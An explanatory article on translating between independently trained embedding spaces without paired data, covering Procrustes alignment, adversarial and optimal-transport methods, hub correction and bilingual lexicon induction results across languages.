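# Translating between the embedding spaces of independently trained models without paired examples

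## Embedding spaces and what it means to translate between them

In machine learning, an embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, text, image or other item. The model that produces embeddings is called an encoder, and its embedding space consists of the vectors it produces and their coordinate system. A good encoder gives texts on the same subject vectors that lie close together, so search engines and document archives use embeddings to measure how similar texts are in meaning.

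Each encoder has its own coordinates, however. Two encoders from different laboratories will usually turn the same sentence into lists of numbers with no visible similarity, and the lists may even differ in length. Translating between embedding spaces means finding a function that takes a vector from one space and returns the vector the other encoder would have produced for the same item. With paired data, meaning items whose embeddings in both spaces are available, this is a routine fitting problem. Unpaired translation (also called unsupervised translation) starts with only a set of vectors from each space and no record of which vectors correspond. Researchers achieved this for the vocabularies of two languages from 2017 onward, for embeddings of whole texts in 2025 and, more coarsely, for images and captions in 2026.

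The usual measure of closeness within a space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

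Nobody writes the coordinates by hand. One common recipe, contrastive training, takes pairs of items that occurred together, such as two words from the same passage, along with random pairs. It then adjusts the network until the dot product of the two embeddings is high for the genuine pairs and low for the random ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out where such training ends up in an idealised world of discrete events. At the optimum, and up to a constant, the dot product of the embeddings of a and b equals their pointwise mutual information:

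log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This is the logarithm of how much more often the two items occur together than chance would produce. A pair that occurs together eight times as often as chance gets log 8, about 2.1, and a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance gets 0.

This explains why similar items land near one another. "Cat" and "dog" appear near many of the same words (vet, fur, food bowl), so they must have nearly equal dot products with each of those words. Two vectors that have nearly equal dot products with a wide enough range of other vectors are themselves nearly equal.

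When training constrains only the dot products between embeddings, rotating the whole space changes neither those products nor the training error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) make this point about word embeddings in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*. The training process doesn't favour a particular rotation either if the network's random starting weights favour no direction, as with the standard Gaussian start. In that case, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, a fixed rotation of the network's activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. The orientation of the finished space therefore varies by chance from run to run, and two encoders can agree perfectly on which items are alike while giving them different values in every coordinate.

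Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by comparing the untranslated vectors that different text encoders, all with 768-dimensional outputs, gave the same texts. For encoders built on different base networks, the average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, and the right vector ranked no better than a random one. For the three encoders built on BERT, the average was between 0.38 and 0.68, and the nearest vector was the right one at least 99% of the time. Presumably, starting from the same network left their spaces oriented in much the same way. Successful translation between two BERT-based encoders is therefore weak evidence that a method works on unrelated encoders, and pairs with different base networks are a better test.

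### Recovering a rotation from known pairs

A toy case in two dimensions shows the whole problem. Two encoders, A and B, embed the same four words.

| Word | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| kitten | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

In both spaces, cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.8, cat and car 0, and dog and car −0.6. But similarities between vectors from different spaces are useless for translation. The vector for "cat" in A has cosine 0 with "cat" in B and cosine 1 with "car" in B, so looking up the nearest vector would translate "cat" as "car".

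Suppose now that the pairs for cat, dog and car are available and kitten is held back. Stack the three A-vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the three B-vectors, in the same order, as the rows of Y. The goal is the orthogonal map W (a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged) that brings XW as close as possible to Y:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖²_F over all W with WᵀW = I

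The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square gives ‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A rotation does not change lengths, so W affects only the last term, and the task is to maximize tr(WᵀXᵀY). Like any matrix, XᵀY has a singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal and non-negative. The trace is then the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix UᵀWV. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when UᵀWV is the identity. This gives the Procrustes solution, W = UVᵀ, which Schönemann published in 1966.

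For the three words the numbers come out cleanly:

```
XᵀY = [ −0.48   1.64 ]      U = [ 0.8  −0.6 ]      Σ = [ 2  0 ]
      [ −1.36   0.48 ]          [ 0.6   0.8 ]          [ 0  1 ]

Vᵀ  = [ −0.6    0.8 ]       W = UVᵀ = [  0   1 ]
      [ −0.8   −0.6 ]                 [ −1   0 ]
```

This W is a quarter turn. It sends cat from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and kitten from (0.96, 0.28) to (−0.28, 0.96), which is where encoder B put them. Because W is also correct for kitten, which was held back, it translates between the spaces rather than only recording the three pairs.

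With real encoders no rotation fits exactly, and the same formula returns the best fit in the least-squares sense. It also needs enough pairs. In 768 dimensions, pairs that span only 100 directions leave the rest of the rotation undetermined, and the formula fills it in arbitrarily. A free linear map would fit the known pairs more closely, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola justify using a rotation on the grounds that nearest-neighbour search and similar uses of word embeddings often rely only on angles and distances, which an orthogonal map preserves.

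### Two ways to proceed without pairs

Now suppose the rows of Y are shuffled and unlabelled. We could compute the map with the Procrustes formula if we knew the correct matching, and we could recover the matching by looking up nearest neighbours if we knew the map. When we know neither, there are two ways to start.

One is to look for a map that makes the two clouds of vectors coincide, and to let the matching fall out of it. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, write this as a single problem in two unknowns:

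minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖Wxᵢ − yⱼ‖² over the map W and the matching T

Tᵢⱼ is the amount of item i in the first space matched to item j in the second. A program can fix W and solve for the best matching T, then fix T and solve for W by Procrustes, and repeat. Each step is easy, but the joint problem has many poor local minima. Schnaus and colleagues report that random starts yield little signal, so success depends almost entirely on a good first guess. Another way to make the two clouds coincide is adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones while the map improves until the network can't tell them apart.

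The other way in never compares coordinates. It matches items so that internal distances agree: if i goes to j and k goes to l, then i and k should be as far apart in the first space as j and l are in the second. This is Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola brought to word embeddings. Write Cᵢₖ for the distance between items i and k in the first space and C′ⱼₗ for the distance between j and l in the second. The objective is

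minimise Σᵢⱼₖₗ L(Cᵢₖ, C′ⱼₗ) Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ over Γ

with L(a, b) = ½(a − b)² as the usual penalty for a disagreement. Γ is a soft matching, a table of non-negative weights whose rows and columns add up to fixed totals (with n items on each side, usually 1/n each). In words: for every two items on one side and every two on the other, charge for the mismatch in distance, in proportion to how strongly Γ matches them up.

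In the toy case with cat, dog and car, using cosines for C, the objective is 0 for the correct matching and 0.44 if cat and car are swapped. Swapping cat and dog gives only 0.08, the lowest of the five possible mistakes. In larger problems too, confusing two similar items barely changes the internal distances, so a small real difference between the encoders is enough to make the wrong matching look better than the right one. We should therefore expect these methods to get the broad layout right well before individual items.

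A sum over all quadruples for 10,000 items on each side has 10¹⁶ terms. For a suitable L, the algorithm Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use reduces this to on the order of 10¹² operations per iteration. However, it is not guaranteed to find a global optimum, and the strict one-to-one version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning no fast exact algorithm is known. For large vocabularies, they match only a subset of the items, then run Procrustes on the guessed pairs to get a map for the rest. The matching also assumes that each item has a counterpart on the other side. Jha and colleagues object that someone holding a stolen database of text embeddings from an unknown encoder will not have such counterparts, so they look for a map that works on unseen texts.

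Both approaches assume that the two spaces are approximately isometric. Two spaces are isometric if the distance between any two items in one equals the distance between the corresponding items in the other. An orthogonal map plus a shift of the origin can carry one set of points exactly onto the other if and only if these distances match. Real embedding spaces are only approximately isometric, and most successes and failures in this field depend on how close they come.

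Isometry alone is not quite enough to recover the correct matching. If "dog" in the toy case lies exactly halfway between "cat" and "car", a mirror reflection swaps "cat" and "car" without changing any distance, so no algorithm that uses only geometry can distinguish the correct matching from the swapped one. The clouds must be asymmetric enough for their shape to identify their members. They must also contain broadly the same sort of thing. Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows at least that the hidden items are texts and what language they are in.

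The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al.) offers a possible reason why separately trained encoders come out nearly isometric. It conjectures that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow, even when their data, objectives and kinds of input differ. In the paper's idealised setting, this happens because every way of observing events that loses no information has the same co-occurrence statistics, and hence the same dot products between embeddings. The paper's measurements of alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and it leaves open whether this is strong agreement under noise or weak agreement.

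### Scoring a translation

To test a translation, researchers hold back some true pairs, translate one side of each and check where the results fall in the target space. Top-1 accuracy, known as precision at 1 in the literature on word translation, is the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour in the target space is the true match. Mean rank is less strict. It is the average position of the true match when all candidates are sorted by closeness to the translated vector, so 1 is perfect. Jha and colleagues score against 8,192 candidates at a time, so random guessing would give a mean rank near 4,096 and a top-1 accuracy of about one in eight thousand.

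A third measure comes with the ungainly name FOSCTTM, for "fraction of samples closer than the true match". If nᵢ is the number of candidates that lie closer to the translated item i than its true match does, then

FOSCTTM = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ/N

with N the number of items. *Benchmarking multi-omics integration algorithms across single-cell RNA and ATAC data*, a comparison of methods in cell biology, where the measure is common, averages it over both directions of translation. Perfect is 0 and chance is 0.5. It is essentially mean rank on a fixed scale, which lets one compare pools of different sizes, but the scale can flatter. A score of 0.05 sounds close to perfect, yet among 8,192 candidates it leaves some 400 wrong answers ahead of the right one.

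Average cosine similarity between the translated vector and the true one can greatly overstate translation quality. Jha and colleagues ran a matching baseline from one encoder (Granite) to another (GTE) that reached an average cosine of 0.85 but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00. This is probably because GTE's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine for wrong matches.

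All these measures score a translation that someone has already made. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, scores how alike two spaces are before any translation. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing neural networks, and its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where the rows of X and Y are the same items in the same order and each column has had its mean subtracted. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, offers a helpful reading: take each encoder's table of dot products between all pairs of items, centre it, treat the whole table as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform scaling, so the three toy words get exactly 1.

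CKA needs the same items in both spaces, correctly matched. Swapping cat and dog in one of the two matrices lowers the toy score to 0.84, and swapping cat and car lowers it to 0.15. Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicts well whether unpaired translation between two encoders will succeed, but it can't be computed without pairs. One can instead search for the matching that makes CKA largest. Schnaus and colleagues show that this search is Gromov-Wasserstein matching in another form, and they use it on clusters of items to get their first guess.

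Raw CKA scores also do not go to zero for unrelated spaces, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The minimum score rises with the number of coordinates and falls with the number of items. For pure independent noise with d coordinates and n items, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), so two encoders of width 768 that output only noise would score about 0.43 over 1,000 items and about 0.01 over 65,000. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items many times and measuring how far the true score exceeds the shuffled ones. After the correction, much of the reported global agreement between vision and language models disappears. There is still agreement on which items are near neighbours, but not on the distances themselves. This weakens the case for unpaired translation between such models, which assumes that distances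 agree.

### Matching vectors, matching meanings, matching behaviour

A good score on any of these measures is evidence that the translated vectors match those the other encoder produces for the same items. People often want to show more than this, such as that the representations have the same meaning in both systems or that the systems will behave alike. These are three separate claims, and any one can be true while another is false.

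An encoder trained on British newspapers and another trained on American ones could well both place "football" near "stadium", "league" and "injury", at similar distances. A translation would then map one vector onto the other even though the word refers to two different games. Term correspondence is a stricter standard, which holds when two agents apply a term to the same cases. Checking it requires comparing the cases to which each agent applies the term. Jha and colleagues go some way towards this when they test separately whether a translated vector still reveals what the original text was about, such as the topic of a tweet.

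Two systems can also agree on meaning but behave differently. For example, two mail-handling programs might flag the same messages as urgent, but one might forward them while the other files them.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), examines how networks' internal representations relate to their outputs. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike may have quite dissimilar representations. A high score for internal similarity does not guarantee similar behaviour either, because every such score deliberately ignores some differences. Klabunde and colleagues give the extreme example of a measure that ignores the order of coordinates. Applied to outputs, it would rate two classifiers as equivalent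 even if one put all its probability on one class and the other put all of it on another. Two networks may also agree on a test only because its inputs are easy, and they can diverge on inputs unlike those in the test.

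## Translating words between languages without a dictionary

Unpaired translation first worked on vocabularies. In this task, called bilingual lexicon induction, a researcher trains one set of word vectors on English text and another on Italian text, then looks for a map that puts "cat" next to "gatto". Researchers can easily measure how often the map is right by checking it against an ordinary dictionary.

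### A linear map from 5,000 known pairs

The earliest work in this line used a dictionary. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text, using a small network that predicts a word from its neighbours. When they plotted the vectors for a few numbers and animals in two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand, the English and Spanish words had nearly the same arrangement. They attributed this to languages sharing concepts grounded in the real world. For example, cats are smaller than dogs in every country, so the words for them have similar relations in each language.

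They took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, got translations from Google Translate, and fitted a matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of a source word and zᵢ that of its translation. W did not have to be orthogonal, or even square: the best English-to-Spanish result came from English vectors with 800 numbers and Spanish vectors with 200. To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by W and returns the target word with the highest cosine similarity.

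On the next 1,000 words, precision at 1 was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Picking the word with the most similar spelling gave 13% and 5%. Training on several billion words of news text raised the Spanish figure to 53%, and the right word was among the top five 75% of the time. The "almost 90%" in the paper's abstract is a top-five figure for about half of the test words, those whose translated vectors were closest to their nearest Spanish word. Correct synonyms were counted as mistakes.

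Xing and colleagues found in 2015 that the translations improve if W has to be orthogonal. This constraint turns the fitting into the Procrustes problem, but the method still needs a dictionary.

### A rotation trained against a discriminator

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) translates words between languages without a dictionary. It uses 300-dimensional fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia, and keeps the 200,000 most frequent words. The method starts with a rough rotation from one language's vectors to the other's, uses it to guess a dictionary, and then fits a better rotation to the guesses.

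The rough rotation comes from adversarial training. Its second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a vector is a translated source vector and not a genuine target one. Its training lowers the loss

L_D = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(source | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ log P(target | yⱼ)

while W is trained on the same expression with the two labels swapped, so that W improves whenever the discriminator gets more answers wrong. The two take turns, on batches of 32 words. Both see only the 50,000 most frequent words, because the vectors of rare words are poorer and including them did slight harm.

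After each update of W, a second small update pulls it back towards an orthogonal matrix:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

If W is orthogonal, WWᵀ is the identity and the update leaves W unchanged. If W stretches some direction by a factor s, the update replaces s with (1 + β)s − βs³, which is closer to 1.

This procedure uses no word pairs. The discriminator can only detect differences in where the two clouds lie, such as a region with many Italian vectors and no translated English ones. A flexible map could remove these differences by bending the English cloud to fit, even if that matched words with different meanings. A rotation can't change the cloud's shape, and in 300 dimensions it has 44,850 free parameters, compared with 15 million numbers in the 50,000 English vectors. A close match between the clouds is therefore unlikely to be an accident.

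The initial map is only roughly right. The next step refines it using frequent words, since rare words have noisier vectors and are more likely to appear in different contexts in the two corpora. It keeps only pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours, so the Italian word closest to "cat" must also have "cat" as its closest English word. This discards many candidates, but most of the remaining pairs are correct. The Procrustes formula then gives the best rotation for these pairs. The process can be repeated with the improved map, though Conneau and colleagues found that further rounds usually added less than one point. They chose among training runs using a criterion that needs no dictionary.

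### Hubs, and the correction for them

Looking up the nearest neighbour of a translated vector can give the wrong word because of hubs, which are points in high-dimensional spaces that are the nearest neighbours of many others. Other points are not the nearest neighbour of any point. If a target word is a hub, the lookup returns it for many unrelated source words and misses their true translations.

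Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine similarity between the translated source word and its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the same average for the target word y and its K nearest translated source words. K was set to 10, and values of 5 and 50 gave essentially the same results.

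Suppose a translated word has cosine 0.60 with a hub and 0.55 with its true translation, so plain lookup returns the hub. The hub is close to many source words, with an average cosine of 0.55 with the ten nearest, while the true translation lies in a sparser region and averages 0.35. If r_T(Wx) is 0.50, CSLS gives the hub 1.20 − 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.15 and the true translation 1.10 − 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.25, so it returns the true translation. The term r_T(Wx) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect this choice, but it affects lookups in the other direction, which the test for mutual neighbours requires.

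Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 source words per language pair against 200,000 target words and counted an answer as correct if it matched any listed translation. The table gives precision at 1, in percent, from English into six languages. The method in the first row uses a 5,000-word dictionary, and the others use none.

| Method | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Esperanto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
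| Procrustes with dictionary, CSLS | 81.4 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 29.3 |
| Adversarial, nearest neighbour | 69.8 | 70.4 | 63.1 | 29.1 | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial, CSLS | 75.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial, refined, CSLS | 81.7 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 28.2 |

Adversarial training alone correctly matches most of the Spanish, French and German words, without any initial information about which words correspond. Adding refinement and CSLS raises accuracy for these languages slightly above that of the dictionary method. Conneau and colleagues attribute this lead partly to refinement, which can use more anchor pairs than the 5,000 in the dictionary. The dictionary method is still 8 points better for Russian and 10 points better for Chinese.

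Two features of the tests make the method look better than it is. One is the test dictionaries, which Conneau and colleagues released in a library called MUSE and which became the standard benchmark. *Comparable Corpora* (2025), a survey of research on texts in different languages that cover similar topics, notes that many of the MUSE pairs have the same word on both sides, so part of every score comes from words that a program could translate by copying.

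The results also depended on using vectors trained on Wikipedia. From English to Italian, the unsupervised method reached 66.2% accuracy with Wikipedia vectors, but only 45.1% with older vectors trained on general web pages. The dictionary method fell almost as far, from 63.7% to 44.9%. Conneau and colleagues found that the embedding algorithm accounted for only about 2 points of the difference and the choice of texts for most of the rest. They suspect that words co-occur in similar ways in different language editions of Wikipedia.

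They also used the word list to translate whole sentences from Esperanto, one word at a time. The translations had a BLEU score of 14.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, which measures overlap with a reference translation. This is very low, although the gist mostly came through. One error was translating "mi", which means "I", as "sorry".

### Starting from similarity profiles

Adversarial training is also unstable. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) ran the code of Conneau and colleagues ten times on each of four language pairs, using vectors trained on web pages and news that did not cover matching subjects. Counting a run as successful if it translated more than 5% of the test words correctly, they had three successes for English–Italian, nine for English–German, six for English–Spanish and none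 for English–Finnish. The 45% figure for English–Italian therefore describes a successful run, while seven of the ten runs on that pair failed.

Their own method uses each word's characteristic list of similarities to all the words in its language, and it needs no discriminator. In the toy example with cat, dog and car, the cosines of "cat" with the three words, itself included, are 1, 0.8 and 0. For "dog" they are 1, 0.8 and −0.6, and for "car" 1, 0 and −0.6. In the other space the same words have the same lists, but the entries are in an unknown order because nobody knows which column corresponds to which word. Sorting every list from high to low makes the lists comparable across languages. Each word's best match is then the word in the other language with the most similar list.

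If the spaces were perfectly isometric and no two words had the same list, this step alone would solve the whole problem. With real English and Italian vectors, the dictionary it produced was right for only 0.52% of words. The average cosine between true translations after the first mapping was 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to known pairs.

That faint signal is enough to start a process called self-learning, which alternates two steps: fit the best orthogonal map to the current dictionary, then build a new dictionary from the nearest neighbours under that map. In 2017 the same three researchers had shown that self-learning can grow a good map from 25 known pairs. From a start as poor as 0.52%, however, it got stuck, so they changed the way the dictionary is built:

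- The program randomly ignores most of the similarities at first, keeping each with probability 0.1, and doubles this probability whenever progress stalls. The dictionary varies a lot in early rounds, which helps the search escape from bad solutions.
- Only the 20,000 most frequent words of each language take part.
- CSLS replaces plain nearest neighbours.
- The program builds the dictionary in both directions and joins the results, so that a few popular target words can't dominate.

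A last step reweights the dimensions of the mapped space and adds one or two points.

Artetxe and colleagues then removed the components one at a time. Without the similarity profiles, self-learning from a random start failed on every pair. Without CSLS, accuracy for English–Italian fell to zero. Hubs evidently do more damage here than in a final lookup, because each wrong dictionary entry they cause distorts the next map. The random omissions made a difference only for Finnish, where the method failed without them.

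Here are the average accuracies in percent on the harder vectors. The adversarial averages leave out failed runs, except for Finnish, where every run failed.

| From English into | Best method with 5,000-word dictionary | Adversarial (successful runs) | Profiles and self-learning (successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 45.3 | 45.2 (3 of 10) | 48.1 (10 of 10) |
| German | 44.1 | 46.8 (9 of 10) | 48.2 (10 of 10) |
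| Finnish | 32.9 | 0.4 (0 of 10) | 32.6 (10 of 10) |
| Spanish | 36.6 | 35.4 (6 of 10) | 37.3 (10 of 10) |

The method also took 7 to 13 minutes per run on a graphics processor, compared with about 45 for the adversarial one. These results are better evidence for unpaired translation than the higher Wikipedia scores, because the corpora had less in common and the method did not need a lucky run to succeed. But all four pairs involve large European languages, and later work found pairs on which this method also fails.

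### Matching whole vocabularies at once

Two other groups replaced the discriminator with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. In word translation, the mass is spread over the words, and a transport plan matches source words to target words.

In *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) jointly learn an orthogonal matrix Q, which maps one language's embeddings to the other's, and a permutation P, which matches the words one to one. Each step of their algorithm uses a sample of a few hundred words from each language rather than the full vocabulary. It finds the best one-to-one matching between the two samples under the current Q, moves Q slightly to reduce the distance between matched words, and projects Q back onto the orthogonal matrices. Most words in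 a sample have no true counterpart in the other, so any single matching is largely wrong, but over thousands of samples the steps still improve Q. Larger samples give better results. After 4,000 steps, precision from English to Spanish was 68.5% with samples of 100 words and 76.3% with samples of 1,600.

They found a starting point by comparing word similarities within each language. Let K_X and K_Y be the tables of dot products between word vectors in each language. The right permutation P of the words should make K_X P and P K_Y nearly equal. Finding the best strict one-to-one matching is NP-hard, so they let P be a soft matching, in which a word can be partly matched to several others. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. They solved it for the 2,500 most frequent words.

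The starting point had a large effect when Grave and colleagues aligned pairs of English embeddings, for which the true matching is known. The embeddings in each pair differed in random seed, training text, context window size or training algorithm. Accuracy was between 39% and 70% from a random start, and at least 98.5% in all four cases from the convex start. When the two embeddings came from different algorithms, the convex solution itself scored 0.00 on the test words, but the later steps still reached 98.5%. As with the similarity profiles, a start that is useless as a dictionary can be close enough to the right rotation for the later steps to find it.

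Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which uses only the distances between words within each language. Their algorithm solves a series of ordinary optimal transport problems. In each round, the penalty for sending word i to word j is low if the current matching Γ sends words similar to i to words similar to j. Solving the problem gives a new Γ, which changes the penalties for the next round, and the process repeats until Γ settles. Their computer's memory limited the matching to 20,000 words per language.

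Hubs are not a problem within Γ, because each target word can receive only a fixed total weight and so cannot be matched to dozens of source words. The translations can therefore be read directly from Γ without a nearest-neighbour search. Only words outside the 20,000 need that search, and CSLS with it.

On the same four-core processor, the matching took 37 minutes per language pair, compared with 957 for the adversarial method. The paper describes the method as needing little or no tuning. Its main setting, λ, controls how soft the matching is, and changing it moved scores by only a few points for close languages. From English to Russian, however, precision was 26.1% with λ at 10⁻⁴ and 45.1% at 10⁻⁵. On the harder vectors, the method reached 49.2% for Italian and 37.6% for Spanish, similar to self-learning, but only 18.3% for Finnish.

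### A translation system on top of the map

By 2019 the mapping methods had nearly the same accuracy on the MUSE benchmark. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction through Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019) asked how much accuracy was lost in the final lookup. They kept the map from their 2018 method but replaced the nearest-neighbour search with a full translation system built without any translated text.

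The system represented each phrase as the average of its word vectors, covering the 400,000 most frequent two-word phrases and the 400,000 most frequent three-word phrases in each language. For each source phrase, it found the 100 nearest target phrases and turned their cosine similarities into probabilities. It combined these probabilities with a language model that scores how natural a five-word sequence is in the target language, and used the result to translate up to 10 million sentences of Wikipedia text. A standard word-alignment program then matched the words in the sentences with those in their machine translations to produce the final dictionary.

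The next table collects precision at 1 on the MUSE test words. The last column averages both directions for all four language pairs.

| Method | Dictionary? | English to Spanish | English to French | English to German | English to Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, CSLS | 5,000 words | 81.4 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Procrustes, refined | yes | 82.7 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
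| Adversarial, refined | no | 81.7 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 72.3 |
| Wasserstein-Procrustes, refined | no | 82.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 43.7 | 73.0 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | no | 81.7 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 45.1 | 69.5 |
| Profiles and self-learning, CSLS | no | 82.5 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| The same map with a translation system | no | 87.0 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 50.4 | 78.9 |

The last two rows use vectors that Artetxe and colleagues trained themselves on a newer copy of Wikipedia, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows. They are exactly comparable with each other, and the translation system gains 4 points on average. The second row comes from Grave and colleagues, who gave the dictionary method the same refinement as the unsupervised ones. This removes most of the unsupervised methods' apparent advantage, leaving them tied with the dictionary method for Spanish, French and German and clearly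 behind it for Russian.

The extra 4 points come from context, which the rotation and nearest-neighbour search ignore because they translate each word alone. The language model, trained on the same monolingual text, estimates which words are likely to follow one another, so a candidate that is close in the embedding space but reads badly in the sentence ranks lower.

### Language models and multilingual encoders

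Much of this work has been superseded, because a single model trained on many languages can translate words when prompted. Li, Korhonen and Vulić compared the two approaches in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* (2023). They tested 18 open models with 0.3 to 13 billion parameters, using prompts with either no examples or five example translations. They chose the examples using the test word's nearest neighbours in fastText space, so the five-example prompts still relied on the older embeddings.

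The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, beat the best mapping methods by a considerable margin on a benchmark whose main results covered English, French, German, Italian and Russian. Language models were less competitive on a second benchmark, which included Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian. Mapping methods also cover more languages because they require only a large amount of text in each.

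Multilingual encoders did not immediately replace mapping. Li and colleagues note that word vectors from these encoders alone still gave worse dictionaries than fastText vectors, because the encoders' training was designed for whole sentences. The strongest mappings at the time combined both kinds of vector. Fine-tuned encoders can do better than mapping. *ProMap* (2023), which trains a multilingual model on known word pairs through prompts, reached 77% from English to German, compared with 59% for self-learning software from Artetxe and colleagues, though on only 257 test words. With fewer than 256 training pairs, the older software scored zero in the same experiments. This is surprising because it can work with no pairs at all. It was presumably run in a mode that relied on the pairs it was given, which were too few to determine a rotation in 300 dimensions.

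Far larger language models have come out since these comparisons, so their lead has presumably grown for languages with plenty of text. But their success is not evidence that two separately trained spaces match, because a multilingual model learns both languages in one set of coordinates. Li and colleagues call a test unsupervised when the prompt contains no example pairs, but the web text used to train the model may well include translated pages and dictionaries.

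Unsupervised translation of whole sentences has also moved to pretrained language models, and it remains fragile. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained small models by back-translation, in which the model translates a sentence into the other language and then learns to recover the original from its own translation. Training often collapsed with a model that knew little Polish. Sometimes the model copied its input unchanged in both directions, which recovered the original perfectly without translating it. Other times it produced nearly the same output whatever the input was. Aharon and colleagues prevented both failures by mixing in about 2% randomly paired sentences, which teach the model which language to write in. Self-learning on word vectors carries a similar risk, because the program also trains on its own guesses and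 can settle on a consistent but wrong answer.

The mapping methods are still used where the two sets of vectors are separate. *TokAlign++* (2026), for example, is a method for giving a language model a new vocabulary. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own embedding. *TokAlign++* treats the old and new vocabularies as two languages and uses bilingual lexicon induction to work out which new token corresponds to which old one.

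## Why word translation fails for some languages, corpora and words

Word translation has succeeded mostly under favourable conditions: large European languages, the same software for both sets of vectors, and texts on similar subjects. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, changed these conditions one at a time. The adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues, which translated four out of five Spanish test words correctly, got almost none right under several of the new conditions.

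### Changing the language, the subject matter and the algorithm

Søgaard and colleagues added six languages to those already tested. Two of them, Finnish and Estonian, build words by adding endings to a stem and have more than ten grammatical cases each, so one English noun corresponds to many forms. In Finnish, "talo" means "house", "talossa" means "in the house" and "talosta" means "out of the house", and each form gets its own vector.

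The table gives precision at 1, in percent, for the adversarial method and for a variant that starts from words spelled the same in both languages. The last column gives a measure of how much the two spaces differ.

| Language pair | Adversarial, no dictionary | Starting from identical words | Difference between spaces (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
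| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |

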